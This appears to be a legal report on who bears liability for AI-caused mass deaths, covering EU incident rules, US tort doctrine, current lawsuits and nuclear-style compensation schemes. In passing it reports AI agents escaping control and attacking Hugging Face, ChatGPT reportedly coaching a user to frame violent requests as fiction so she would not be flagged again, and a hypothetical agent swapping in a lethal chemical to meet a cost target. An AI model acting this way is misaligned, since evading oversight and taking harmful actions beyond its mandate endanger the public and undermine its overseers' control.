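- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The first three risks closely match SB 53's routes but lack the qualifications that narrow them. For example, under the Code, companies must also consider cyberattacks carried out with meaningful human oversight, such as those by a criminal gang that checks its model's work. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. They decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, much as companies do in California, and may release a model only if it stays within that limit. But they must show their reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

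Most of the leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the AI Act and must show the European Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

The Code also turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out.

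| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has five times as long to report a death as a failed power grid, which is odd. The shorter deadline for the grid makes some sense if the purpose is to help officials contain an emergency that is still getting worse. But an outbreak can get worse just as a blackout can, and this timetable has no equivalent of the 24-hour alert that the American laws require when more deaths are imminent.

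The second row covers cybersecurity breaches, which the act's own definition doesn't mention. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face arguably fits that row, although California's reporting rule didn't cover it.

### Does the act prohibit AI that causes mass deaths?

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the EU bans outright, and none is defined by mass deaths. The original act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), listed eight, including social scoring and several uses of biometric data. The closest is a ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A chatbot that manipulated hundreds of users into suicide might violate it, but the ban would not cover a model that answers a terrorist's questions about nerve agents, because the model isn't manipulating anyone.

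In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A company violates them if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A ban that applied the same test to instructions for a nerve agent would be close to the ban on deployment in California's vetoed SB 1047, but European legislators did not use the test for weapons.

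EU lawmakers may have thought that the duty to mitigate systemic risks was enough, but it carries a much lower penalty than the new bans, which include non-consensual AI-generated nudes. The bans took effect on 2 December, and breaking them can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A provider that fails to mitigate the risk of a pandemic faces a fine of at most €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

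### Sixty deaths in France

Suppose a company called Elm has €10 billion in worldwide turnover, has signed the Code, and offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. The model materially helps a group make a nerve agent, which the group releases in Lyon on 1 March 2027, killing 60 people. Elm's staff find the group's conversations with the model on 2 March.

Elm's first report must reach the AI Office by 12 March. If Elm uses all ten days, it must send updates by 9 April and 7 May, and every four weeks after that until it resolves the incident. If it resolves the incident on 20 May, the final report is due by 19 July. Elm must also inform the French authorities "as appropriate", which sets no deadline.

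These dates would be the same if only one person had died. If the attack had also seriously and irreversibly disrupted the region's power supply, the first report would be due on 4 March. If everyone had survived with serious injuries, Elm would have until 17 March. New York's law, if it covers Elm's model, would require Elm to report the deaths in Lyon within 72 hours, a week before its report to Brussels was due.

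The deaths do not by themselves make Elm liable to a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out the rule: the Commission can fine a provider that broke the act intentionally or negligently, for example by carelessly leaving out a weapons test that it needed to assess the risk. The maximum is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Elm it is

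0.03 × €10 billion = €300 million.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Cedar's worst case across three American states, also after 60 deaths, was $14 million.

The Commission must consider the "nature, gravity and duration" of the breach, so the fine for a report filed a few days late should be far below the maximum. The text leaves it somewhat unclear whether two breaches, such as the missing test and a misleading answer to investigators, would fall under a single maximum fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The families receive none of the money and would have to sue in national courts, in some cases under rules based on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive.

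### Enforcement since August 2026

By early December, the Commission had fined no model provider under these rules and had mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

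The Commission took a firmer tone after the summer's hacking incidents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies.

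It is unclear whether the act covers accidents during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but the duty to mitigate risks extends to those from a model's "development". People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

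One way to reconcile the two provisions is to apply the duties to any model the company has put on the market, including how it built and tested that model, but not to models it has never released. The attack on Hugging Face involved both a released model and an unreleased one, so on this reading the act might cover only the released model's part in it. That would be a serious gap, because a model that escapes its developer's control may well do so before release. SB 53, though narrow, explicitly covers internal use.

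Once a model is on sale, the Commission can test it with as much access as the company's employees have, and can make the company switch off any logging that would record the tests. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires only urgency, "due to a risk of serious damage" to health or another public interest, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the act. Dogwood's broken weapons filter would probably meet both conditions, because leaving it unrepaired looks like a failure to mitigate. The Commission would not have to show that an attack was about to happen.

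### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, companies whose systems took at least 10^26 operations to train must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Separate duties apply to "high-impact" AI, an open-ended category of systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in fields such as healthcare, drinking water and nuclear power. The hospital's dosing software could fall into that category. The science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the fine for ignoring the order is at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

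China has no general AI statute. An amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision of AI but doesn't define a major risk. In September 2025, a national standards committee published more specific guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. It discusses loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It grades risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely, but doesn't set a number of victims for any grade.

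China classifies industrial accidents partly by the number of people killed. Under a 2007 State Council regulation, an accident is "especially major" if it kills at least 30 people, seriously injures at least 100, or causes at least 100 million yuan in direct losses. The State Council or a department it authorises then investigates. If an AI agent caused an explosion that killed 60 people at a chemical plant, the regulation would probably apply because the deaths happened at an industrial site, not because AI caused them.

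The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests many of them before release, but companies cooperate voluntarily and the institute cannot block a model. In a disaster, ministers might use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets them make emergency regulations, including bans on particular activities, when an event threatens "serious damage to human welfare". Loss of life can qualify, with no minimum number of deaths. Such a ban lapses after 30 days unless ministers make it again.

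### A number or an open standard?

SB 53's casualty threshold gives companies less certainty about their obligations than it seems to, because most doubtful cases under that law depend on its other wording rather than the death toll. Certainty is the usual argument for such a threshold, but European companies get most of theirs from the Code, which names the risks and deadlines and has no casualty figure.

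The weakness of the European approach is clearer in reporting. Suppose that 100 million people in the EU use one chatbot. At roughly the EU's average suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 people a year, about

100 million × 0.0001 = 10,000

of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If the provider learned of worrying conversations in only 2% of those cases, it would have 200 deaths a year to assess, and each time it would have to decide whether the chatbot "indirectly" led to the death. Cautious companies might report them all and bury the AI Office in paper. Others might report almost none and have a respectable argument for it.

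A threshold of 50 would remove that burden, but it would also remove any chance of noticing a pattern in the 200 deaths. Setting the threshold too high seems the worse mistake, because an agency that gets too many reports can sort through them or publish guidance on what "indirectly" means, but it can't investigate deaths it doesn't know about.

Open-ended standards also leave more room for politics. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has said that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. That is a sensible instinct but a poor legal test, because it would punish companies for being candid about their models. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. If the Commission withdrew an American model because of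 a risk it considered unacceptable but left a European one on the market, it would have to justify the difference without a numerical threshold that only the American model had crossed.

A casualty threshold wouldn't help much with that, since the Commission would still have to estimate deaths that had not happened. It would help more if the Commission published the weapons tests a model must pass and applied them to every provider. A company could then check whether its model passes before release, and a court could review the Commission's decision afterwards.

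## If an AI system killed many people today, whom could the victims sue?

The victims' families could sue the person who used the system to kill, any business that deployed it carelessly, and the company that developed it. A killer rarely has much money, so the claims against companies usually matter most. These claims rest on tort law, the rules under which courts make one person compensate another for an injury, and most of those rules are much older than AI. By early December 2026, no American court appears to have ordered the developer of a chatbot to pay for a death. But in August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly liable for a death in a crash involving its Autopilot driving system, and the court entered judgment for about $243 million.

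Imagine a man in Sacramento wants to poison the guests at a wedding. A chatbot from a company called Fir guides him through making a toxin and corrects his mistakes. He puts the toxin in the food, and 60 people die. The police arrest him, but he owns little more than a car.

| Claim against Fir | What the families must prove | Where the claim is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Fir failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the deaths | Fir may have had no duty to protect strangers from a criminal |
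| Defective product | The model was a product, and a defect in it caused the deaths | A court may treat the chatbot as a service, or its answers as information |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Releasing the model was highly dangerous even with reasonable care | Millions of people use chatbots, and the poisoner did the killing |

### Negligence and the poisoner's crime

Fir would first argue that it had no duty to protect the wedding guests. American law does not usually require a company to protect strangers from someone else's crime, unless the company created the danger or had a special relationship with the criminal or the victim.

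OpenAI is making this argument in suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025 it closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account over violent content but did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that one plaintiff, a victim's husband, invoked psychotherapists' duty to protect people whom a patient threatens. The California Supreme Court recognised that duty in *Tarasoff* (1976). OpenAI's lawyers answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

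The wedding families have a better argument than the one from *Tarasoff*. Fir's chatbot made an existing danger worse by supplying a method, whereas a therapist who stays silent only fails to stop one. Fir would describe the same events as a failure to block one bad user among millions, and the outcome could depend heavily on which description the judge accepted.

If Fir had a duty, the families would next have to show that it was careless. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey concluded in a 2024 RAND report, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, that developers greatly increase their exposure to liability if they neglect the industry's leading safety practices, such as rigorously attacking their own safeguards before release. If Fir's rivals all blocked the poisoner's questions, Fir would have trouble explaining why it didn't. But even a good filter sometimes fails,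 so the poisoner's success would not by itself prove negligence.

The families must also show that the chatbot made a difference. If the man could have found the same instructions in an afternoon at a library, Fir's carelessness may have changed nothing. His conversations with the chatbot would be the best evidence. They would help the families a great deal if they showed the chatbot fixing many failed attempts, one by one.

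A deliberate crime can also defeat a claim, because courts often hold that it breaks the causal chain between an earlier careless act and the harm. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected claims by victims of the Oklahoma City bombing against companies they linked to the bombers' fertiliser. Courts usually make an exception when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In the September 11 litigation, a federal judge in 2003 let families sue airlines and security companies because the purpose of screening passengers is to keep attackers off planes.

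Fir looks more like the airlines than the fertiliser maker. Fertiliser has an ordinary use, and its maker never hears what a buyer plans to do with it, but a filter for questions about toxins exists because some users may want to poison people. The comparison with the airlines would be weaker if the man had posed convincingly as a toxicology student. According to the RAND report, there is considerable uncertainty about how courts will treat misuse by third parties, and states might differ markedly.

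Foreseeability is probably less of an obstacle than it seems. Fir need only have foreseen harm of the same general kind, not this man or this wedding. A large developer that has published a framework on chemical and biological weapons can't easily claim that it never considered a chemical attack. OpenAI has nevertheless argued that it could not have known the plans of the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is stronger against a claim that the company should have warned someone than against a claim that it should have built a safer model.

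Even a successful negligence claim may not recover everything from Fir. In California, a negligent defendant pays for non-economic losses, such as the loss of a spouse's companionship, only in proportion to its share of the fault. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a bar with poor security paid only 20% of a customer's non-economic losses because the jury blamed mostly the man who attacked him. If a jury assigned Fir the same share, and each family had lost $2 million in income and $3 million in other ways, Fir would owe

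60 × ($2 million + 0.20 × $3 million) = $156 million

out of total losses of $300 million. The poisoner would owe the rest, and the families would almost certainly never see it.

Many such cases never reach a jury. In 2017 a gunman firing from a Las Vegas hotel killed 60 people. Three years later the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, settled the victims' claims for $800 million without admitting liability, with its insurers paying most of the money. An AI developer might also settle if its defense were weak and a jury were likely to sympathize with the victims.

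### Can a broken safety promise prove negligence?

SB 53 gives victims no right to sue, but they could still use a violation of it to help prove negligence. The act requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so if Fir promised in its framework to test its filter and didn't, it violated the act. Under California's Evidence Code, courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it violated a law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that class of people. The defendant can rebut the presumption.

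Fir would reply that SB 53 is a transparency law, meant to inform the public rather than to protect people like the wedding guests. The families could point out that the act defines catastrophic risk by deaths and injuries, and that it requires developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them. The families' reading seems better for a disaster with 60 victims. If only ten guests had died, Fir could also argue that the act required its framework to address only much larger events.

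Without the presumption, a jury could still hear about the skipped test, because a company's own rules are some evidence of what it considered careful. Tort law generally treats a statute as a minimum, so Fir could still lose even if it had faithfully followed a lax framework.

The findings at the start of SB 53 could help too, though less directly. One finding is that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care." It creates no enforceable duty, but judges consider public policy when deciding whether a duty exists, and the families could cite the finding as evidence that the Legislature expected developers to be careful in proportion to the danger. In another finding, which AGORA reproduces, legislators described frontier AI frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already adopted. A smaller developer has no obligation to publish a framework, but a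 plaintiff could use that finding to ask why the developer had none.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict product liability, the families would not have to prove that Fir was careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. People who never bought or used the product can also sue, so the guests' families would qualify.

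Victims would first have to persuade the court that the AI system is a product. The leading decision came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit that a mother filed in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. As Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* explains, the judge treated the app as a product because the mother's claims concerned design features, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed.

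OpenAI rejects that approach. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that the company has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, and that the product claims would probably fail if a court agreed. The label matters less in negligence claims, because a company can also be liable for providing a service carelessly.

In the wedding case, Fir can also argue that the information that killed the guests is not a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two readers relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate what they picked and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. *Garcia* helps these families less than it first appears to, because a filter against poison recipes deals almost entirely with the ideas in a conversation, while age checks have little to do with them.

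The families could answer that a chatbot, unlike a book, can respond to a user's failed experiment by explaining what went wrong. That seems accurate, but a court would be extending the law if it accepted the argument. The families would also want to prove that a safer design was available, perhaps by showing that a rival's model refused to answer the same questions and was still useful to chemists.

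### Abnormally dangerous activities

The third route goes back to cases about blasting and stored explosives. Many courts impose strict liability for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Families would then not need to prove a defect or a careless decision.

The wedding case fits this doctrine badly, because the chatbot would have poisoned nobody if everyone involved, including the man who put toxin in the food, had taken reasonable care. Chatbots are also in very common use, although the families could argue that the relevant activity is training and releasing frontier models, which only a few companies do. A criminal's involvement doesn't always defeat such a claim. In *Yukon Equipment* (1978), the Alaska Supreme Court held a company strictly liable after thieves deliberately blew up its explosives store. But explosives can destroy a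 neighbourhood no matter who handles them, and courts have mostly refused to extend the doctrine to gun sales, where the harm also depends on someone misusing the product.

Law professor Gabriel Weil, who criticized Illinois's liability shield, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous activities. His strongest argument is that nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so even careful developers put others at risk. This argument is more persuasive when a model escapes human control than when a murderer gets information from one.

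### Platforms and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post. Fir would struggle to use this defense, because its own model wrote the instructions. Eugene Volokh, a specialist in free-speech law, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) that Congress protected companies that carry other people's messages, not companies that create new ones. A Munich court took a similar view under German law when it treated false claims in Google's AI search summaries as Google's own statements.

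Volokh was writing about defamation, where the model invents something false. A poison recipe may be accurate and already online, which gives Fir a slightly better argument that the information came from somebody else. But the chatbot selected the recipe, explained it and adapted it to the man's kitchen.

Section 230 has also become less useful for ending a case early. On 10 August 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the law is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon object in *section 230*, a series of posts on Techdirt, that the law's main benefit was getting weak cases dismissed at once.

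The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. In the Florida State cases, OpenAI argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow has replied that free speech does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

The closest precedent is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A man followed a manual for contract killers and murdered three people, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect the manual's publisher from a lawsuit by the victims' families. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. Fir had no such intent, so *Rice* leaves open whether a developer can owe damages for dangerous instructions it gave out by mistake.

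The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. A ruling about social media points to a narrower way to answer a free-speech defence. On 9 June 2026, a Californian judge upheld a $6 million jury verdict for a young woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had damaged her mental health. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026), the judge separated liability for content from liability for harmful design. The families would therefore try to keep the trial on Fir's testing and filters, while Fir's lawyers would focus on the text the poisoner received.

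### The cases so far

| Case | Deaths | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; the companies then settled |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, San Francisco | Several suicides and one murder, among other harms | A court coordinated the first 12 cases in February 2026 |
| Soelberg estate v. OpenAI | A man's suicide after he killed his mother | On 13 April 2026 a federal judge let the suit continue beside a state one |
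| Florida State University shooting | Two people in April 2025 | OpenAI asked the court in November 2026 to dismiss the amended suits |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Eight people in February 2026 | On 3 December 2026 a judge ordered most of the chat logs unsealed |

Character.AI and its partner Google settled the *Garcia* suit and a separate suit over a 13-year-old girl's suicide, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review the *Garcia* ruling, and other trial judges can follow it or ignore it.

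The San Francisco cases mostly concern harm to the chatbot's own users. The case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself, is closer to a mass killing because she had no part in the conversations that allegedly convinced him she was spying on him. Her estate is suing in state court, and his is suing in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let both suits continue, partly because the cause of her death is a separate question from the cause of his. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable for either death.

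Tumbler Ridge most closely resembles the wedding case. Families, survivors, the school district and the government of British Columbia have filed 41 suits. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's own investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the company's public relations side overruled them. OpenAI denies that the investigators were overruled in this way, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). It says the messages did not meet its threshold for contacting the police, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not reporting the account.

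Negligence would be easier to prove here than in the wedding case, because people at OpenAI had read some of the messages, while Fir may have known nothing about its user. But OpenAI points out that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Van Rootselaar also opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her to present violent requests as fiction so that the system would never flag her again, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* (2026). If the plaintiffs can confirm this from the logs, they will have evidence of a faulty design as well as of a failure to warn.

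CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley allowed only narrow redactions, including of advice on making explosives and other weapons. On 17 December she is due to hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia. The move could greatly reduce any damages, because Canadian courts generally award much less than American juries for non-economic losses.

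State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight coordinated state suits on 14 October alone, and many of their claims resemble those the states had just settled with Meta. These suits may change how OpenAI runs its chatbot, but other victims would learn far more about their own prospects from a trial verdict for the relatives of someone killed by a user.

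### If the model acts without human direction

In a version of this case without a poisoner, a catering company lets an agent built on Fir's model order its ingredients and adjust its recipes. To meet a cost target, the agent replaces a food additive with a cheaper industrial chemical, and the same 60 guests die, though nobody wanted to hurt them.

Fir loses several of its defences. No crime interrupts the causal chain, and the First Amendment has little to do with buying a chemical. The families can also sue the caterer, which sold the poisoned food and would probably be strictly liable for it. That is their strongest claim, but a small caterer might have only $5 million of insurance against $300 million of losses, so the families would still need to win against Fir to recover most of their losses.

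California's AB 316, in force since the start of 2026, bars both companies from blaming the agent. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The rule has no compute or revenue threshold, and it applies to Fir, the caterer and any software firm that built the agent.

According to Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), no defendant was known to have won with this defence. The analysis cites an attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a passenger a discount that didn't exist. The airline called the chatbot "a separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. AB 316 therefore ruled out an argument that courts were already likely to reject, before a company could try it with a more capable system and more money at stake.

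The act does not make anyone strictly liable. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that it would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, and legislators added wording in September 2025 to reassure them. A defendant can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Fir could argue that the caterer ignored its instructions and gave the agent too much freedom, and the caterer could argue that Fir advertised the agent as safe for kitchens.

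Fir could also argue that nobody could have predicted such a substitution. The statute permits this argument but bans a very similar one, that the agent acted on its own, so courts will have to draw a line between them. The families should win on this point if courts ask only whether harm from an agent's bad purchases was foreseeable in general. But if courts ask whether Fir could have predicted this particular purchase, the ban will achieve little, because the more autonomous a system is, the harder its particular decisions are to predict. The law firm Baker Botts fairly calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

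### When the damages exceed what the company has

Damages for sixty deaths would not bankrupt a large developer, but damages for 100,000 deaths from a pathogen, as in Dogwood's case, would. The families would then recover even less than the company was worth, because secured lenders are paid first and legal fees would be high. The shareholders would lose their shares but would not normally owe the families anything.

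A company that can't pay for the worst disasters also has too little reason to prevent them. Weil proposes collecting the shortfall in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, normally only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would let courts award them without malice or recklessness when a model causes modest harm in a way that could have caused a catastrophe.

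Say that Fir is worth $10 billion and that its agents have a 20% chance each year of causing an accident with $20 million of damage. The same flaw has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster with $500 billion of damage. Fir could pay only $10 billion of that, so the expected loss that nobody could collect is

0.0001 × ($500 billion − $10 billion) = $49 million a year.

To charge Fir for it, courts would add to each small accident

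$49 million ÷ 0.20 = $245 million.

Fir's expected payments would rise from $5 million a year to $54 million, which equals the expected harm. A safety measure that costs $20 million a year and halves both risks would prevent $27 million of expected harm, so Fir should adopt it. The measure would save Fir only $2.5 million under ordinary damages, but the full $27 million under Weil's rule.

The proposal's great merit is that the company pays before the catastrophe, while it still exists. The proposal also rewards any precaution that works, even one that no regulator has thought of. But the size of the award depends on the probability of the catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the award should be $2.45 billion, and if it is 1 in 100,000, $24.5 million. Experts could defend either figure to a jury in good faith.

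Weil's awards could also conflict with constitutional law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and $245 million is more than 12 times $20 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, but Weil's awards would reflect a risk to the whole public. A legislature could help by stating that the awards are meant to price a risk, not to punish, though a defendant would certainly challenge that in court. California would need new legislation anyway, because its statute requires malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages.

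The rule could also encourage secrecy, because a developer that expects to pay $245 million for a $20 million accident has a strong reason to settle quietly with the victim and hide what the accident revealed. And some catastrophes may happen without a smaller accident first, so courts would have no earlier chance to charge the developer for the risk. For example, the first pathogen that someone makes with a model's help might kill 100,000 people.

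Weil's proposal would work best where small failures are common and clearly related to large ones. The July attack on Hugging Face is plausibly such a small failure. Nobody died, but the company could presumably claim the cost of repairing its systems, and a court following Weil would consider what similar agents might have done to a power grid. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that more money is available for the disasters that happen anyway.

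### The European directives

Elm, the imaginary developer whose model helped a group release a nerve agent in Lyon in March 2027, would face clearer rules on several of these questions. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes producers strictly liable for deaths and injuries caused by defective products. Software, including AI systems used over the internet, counts as a product, so Elm could not avoid the directive by calling its chatbot a service.

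If Elm released the model in October 2026, the old directive of 1985 would apply, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one. Since developers constantly update their models, the parties might spend months arguing over which version the attackers used and how much it differed from the October version.

The new directive also eases the burden of proof. Once the families have made a plausible case, a court can order Elm to disclose relevant evidence. If Elm refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if Elm broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, and the families would argue that the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks is such a requirement. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect or a causal link would be excessively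 difficult, the families need only show that it is likely. Elm can rebut each presumption.

The attackers' crime would not reduce what Elm owed, because under the directive a producer remains fully liable to the victims when a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm. On this point the Lyon families would be in a much stronger position than the Sacramento families, if they could show that the defect helped cause the harm.

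Elm's best defence would be that a recipe for a nerve agent is information, not a product, an argument that succeeded in the mushroom case. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, giving the contents of e-books as an example. The families would reply that they were suing over the AI system, which lacked a safeguard the public is entitled to expect. The directive's text mostly supports the families, but no court has interpreted it yet. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who published a model for free would not be strictly liable.

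The 1985 directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, at no less than 70 million ECU (the euro's predecessor). Germany set its cap at €85 million. Split equally, that would give 60 families about €1.4 million each but 1,000 families only €85,000 each, so the cap hurt victims most in the largest disasters. Victims could still claim more under ordinary negligence law if they could prove fault. The new directive no longer lets member states set a cap.

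In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with those negligence claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Families who want to sue a business that merely used a model carelessly, as the caterer did, must therefore rely on each member state's own law.

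Now that the cap is gone, the Lyon families can claim all their losses from Elm, but they might not be paid in full. The directive doesn't require Elm to carry insurance, and if the losses exceeded what the company owned, the families would have to share whatever was left.

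## How do these laws differ from the regimes for nuclear accidents, terrorism and other catastrophes?

If an American nuclear reactor has a severe accident, insurers and reactor operators are already committed to paying the public up to about $16.3 billion. Nobody has committed any money in advance for an equally large disaster that an AI model contributes to. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois don't create a compensation fund, require developers to carry insurance, or promise public money for losses a developer can't cover. The regimes for terrorism, emergency medicines, oil spills and falling satellites each do at least one of these.

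### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, power companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the whole risk. Congress addressed both concerns in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires operators to arrange money for victims in advance and, in return, limits their liability.

The act applies to any "nuclear incident" that injures people or damages property, with no minimum number of victims. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, says in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that the act covers accidents that follow theft or sabotage. It does not cover acts of war.

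Each large plant must carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms, currently $500 million per site. A pool of insurance companies called American Nuclear Insurers provides it, and the $500 million is the total for the site's lifetime. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site.

If an accident costs more than that, every operator of a large reactor must help pay, wherever the accident happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts each reactor's maximum share at about $158 million, plus a possible 5% surcharge, and counts 95 reactors in the scheme. Operators pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident.

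The money also covers anyone else who turns out to be liable. If a defective pump caused the accident, victims could sue the pump's manufacturer, but the same insurance and the same pool would pay. Victims would not have to find out which company was to blame to know whether money was available.

### A $30 billion accident

For an accident at one reactor that does $30 billion of damage to the public, the available money is

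$0.5 billion + 95 × $158 million + 95 × $7.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion.

The first term is the plant's own insurance, the second is the operators' contributions, and the third is the surcharge. Nobody in the industry owes the remaining $13.7 billion. Without more money, victims would receive about 54 cents per dollar of loss.

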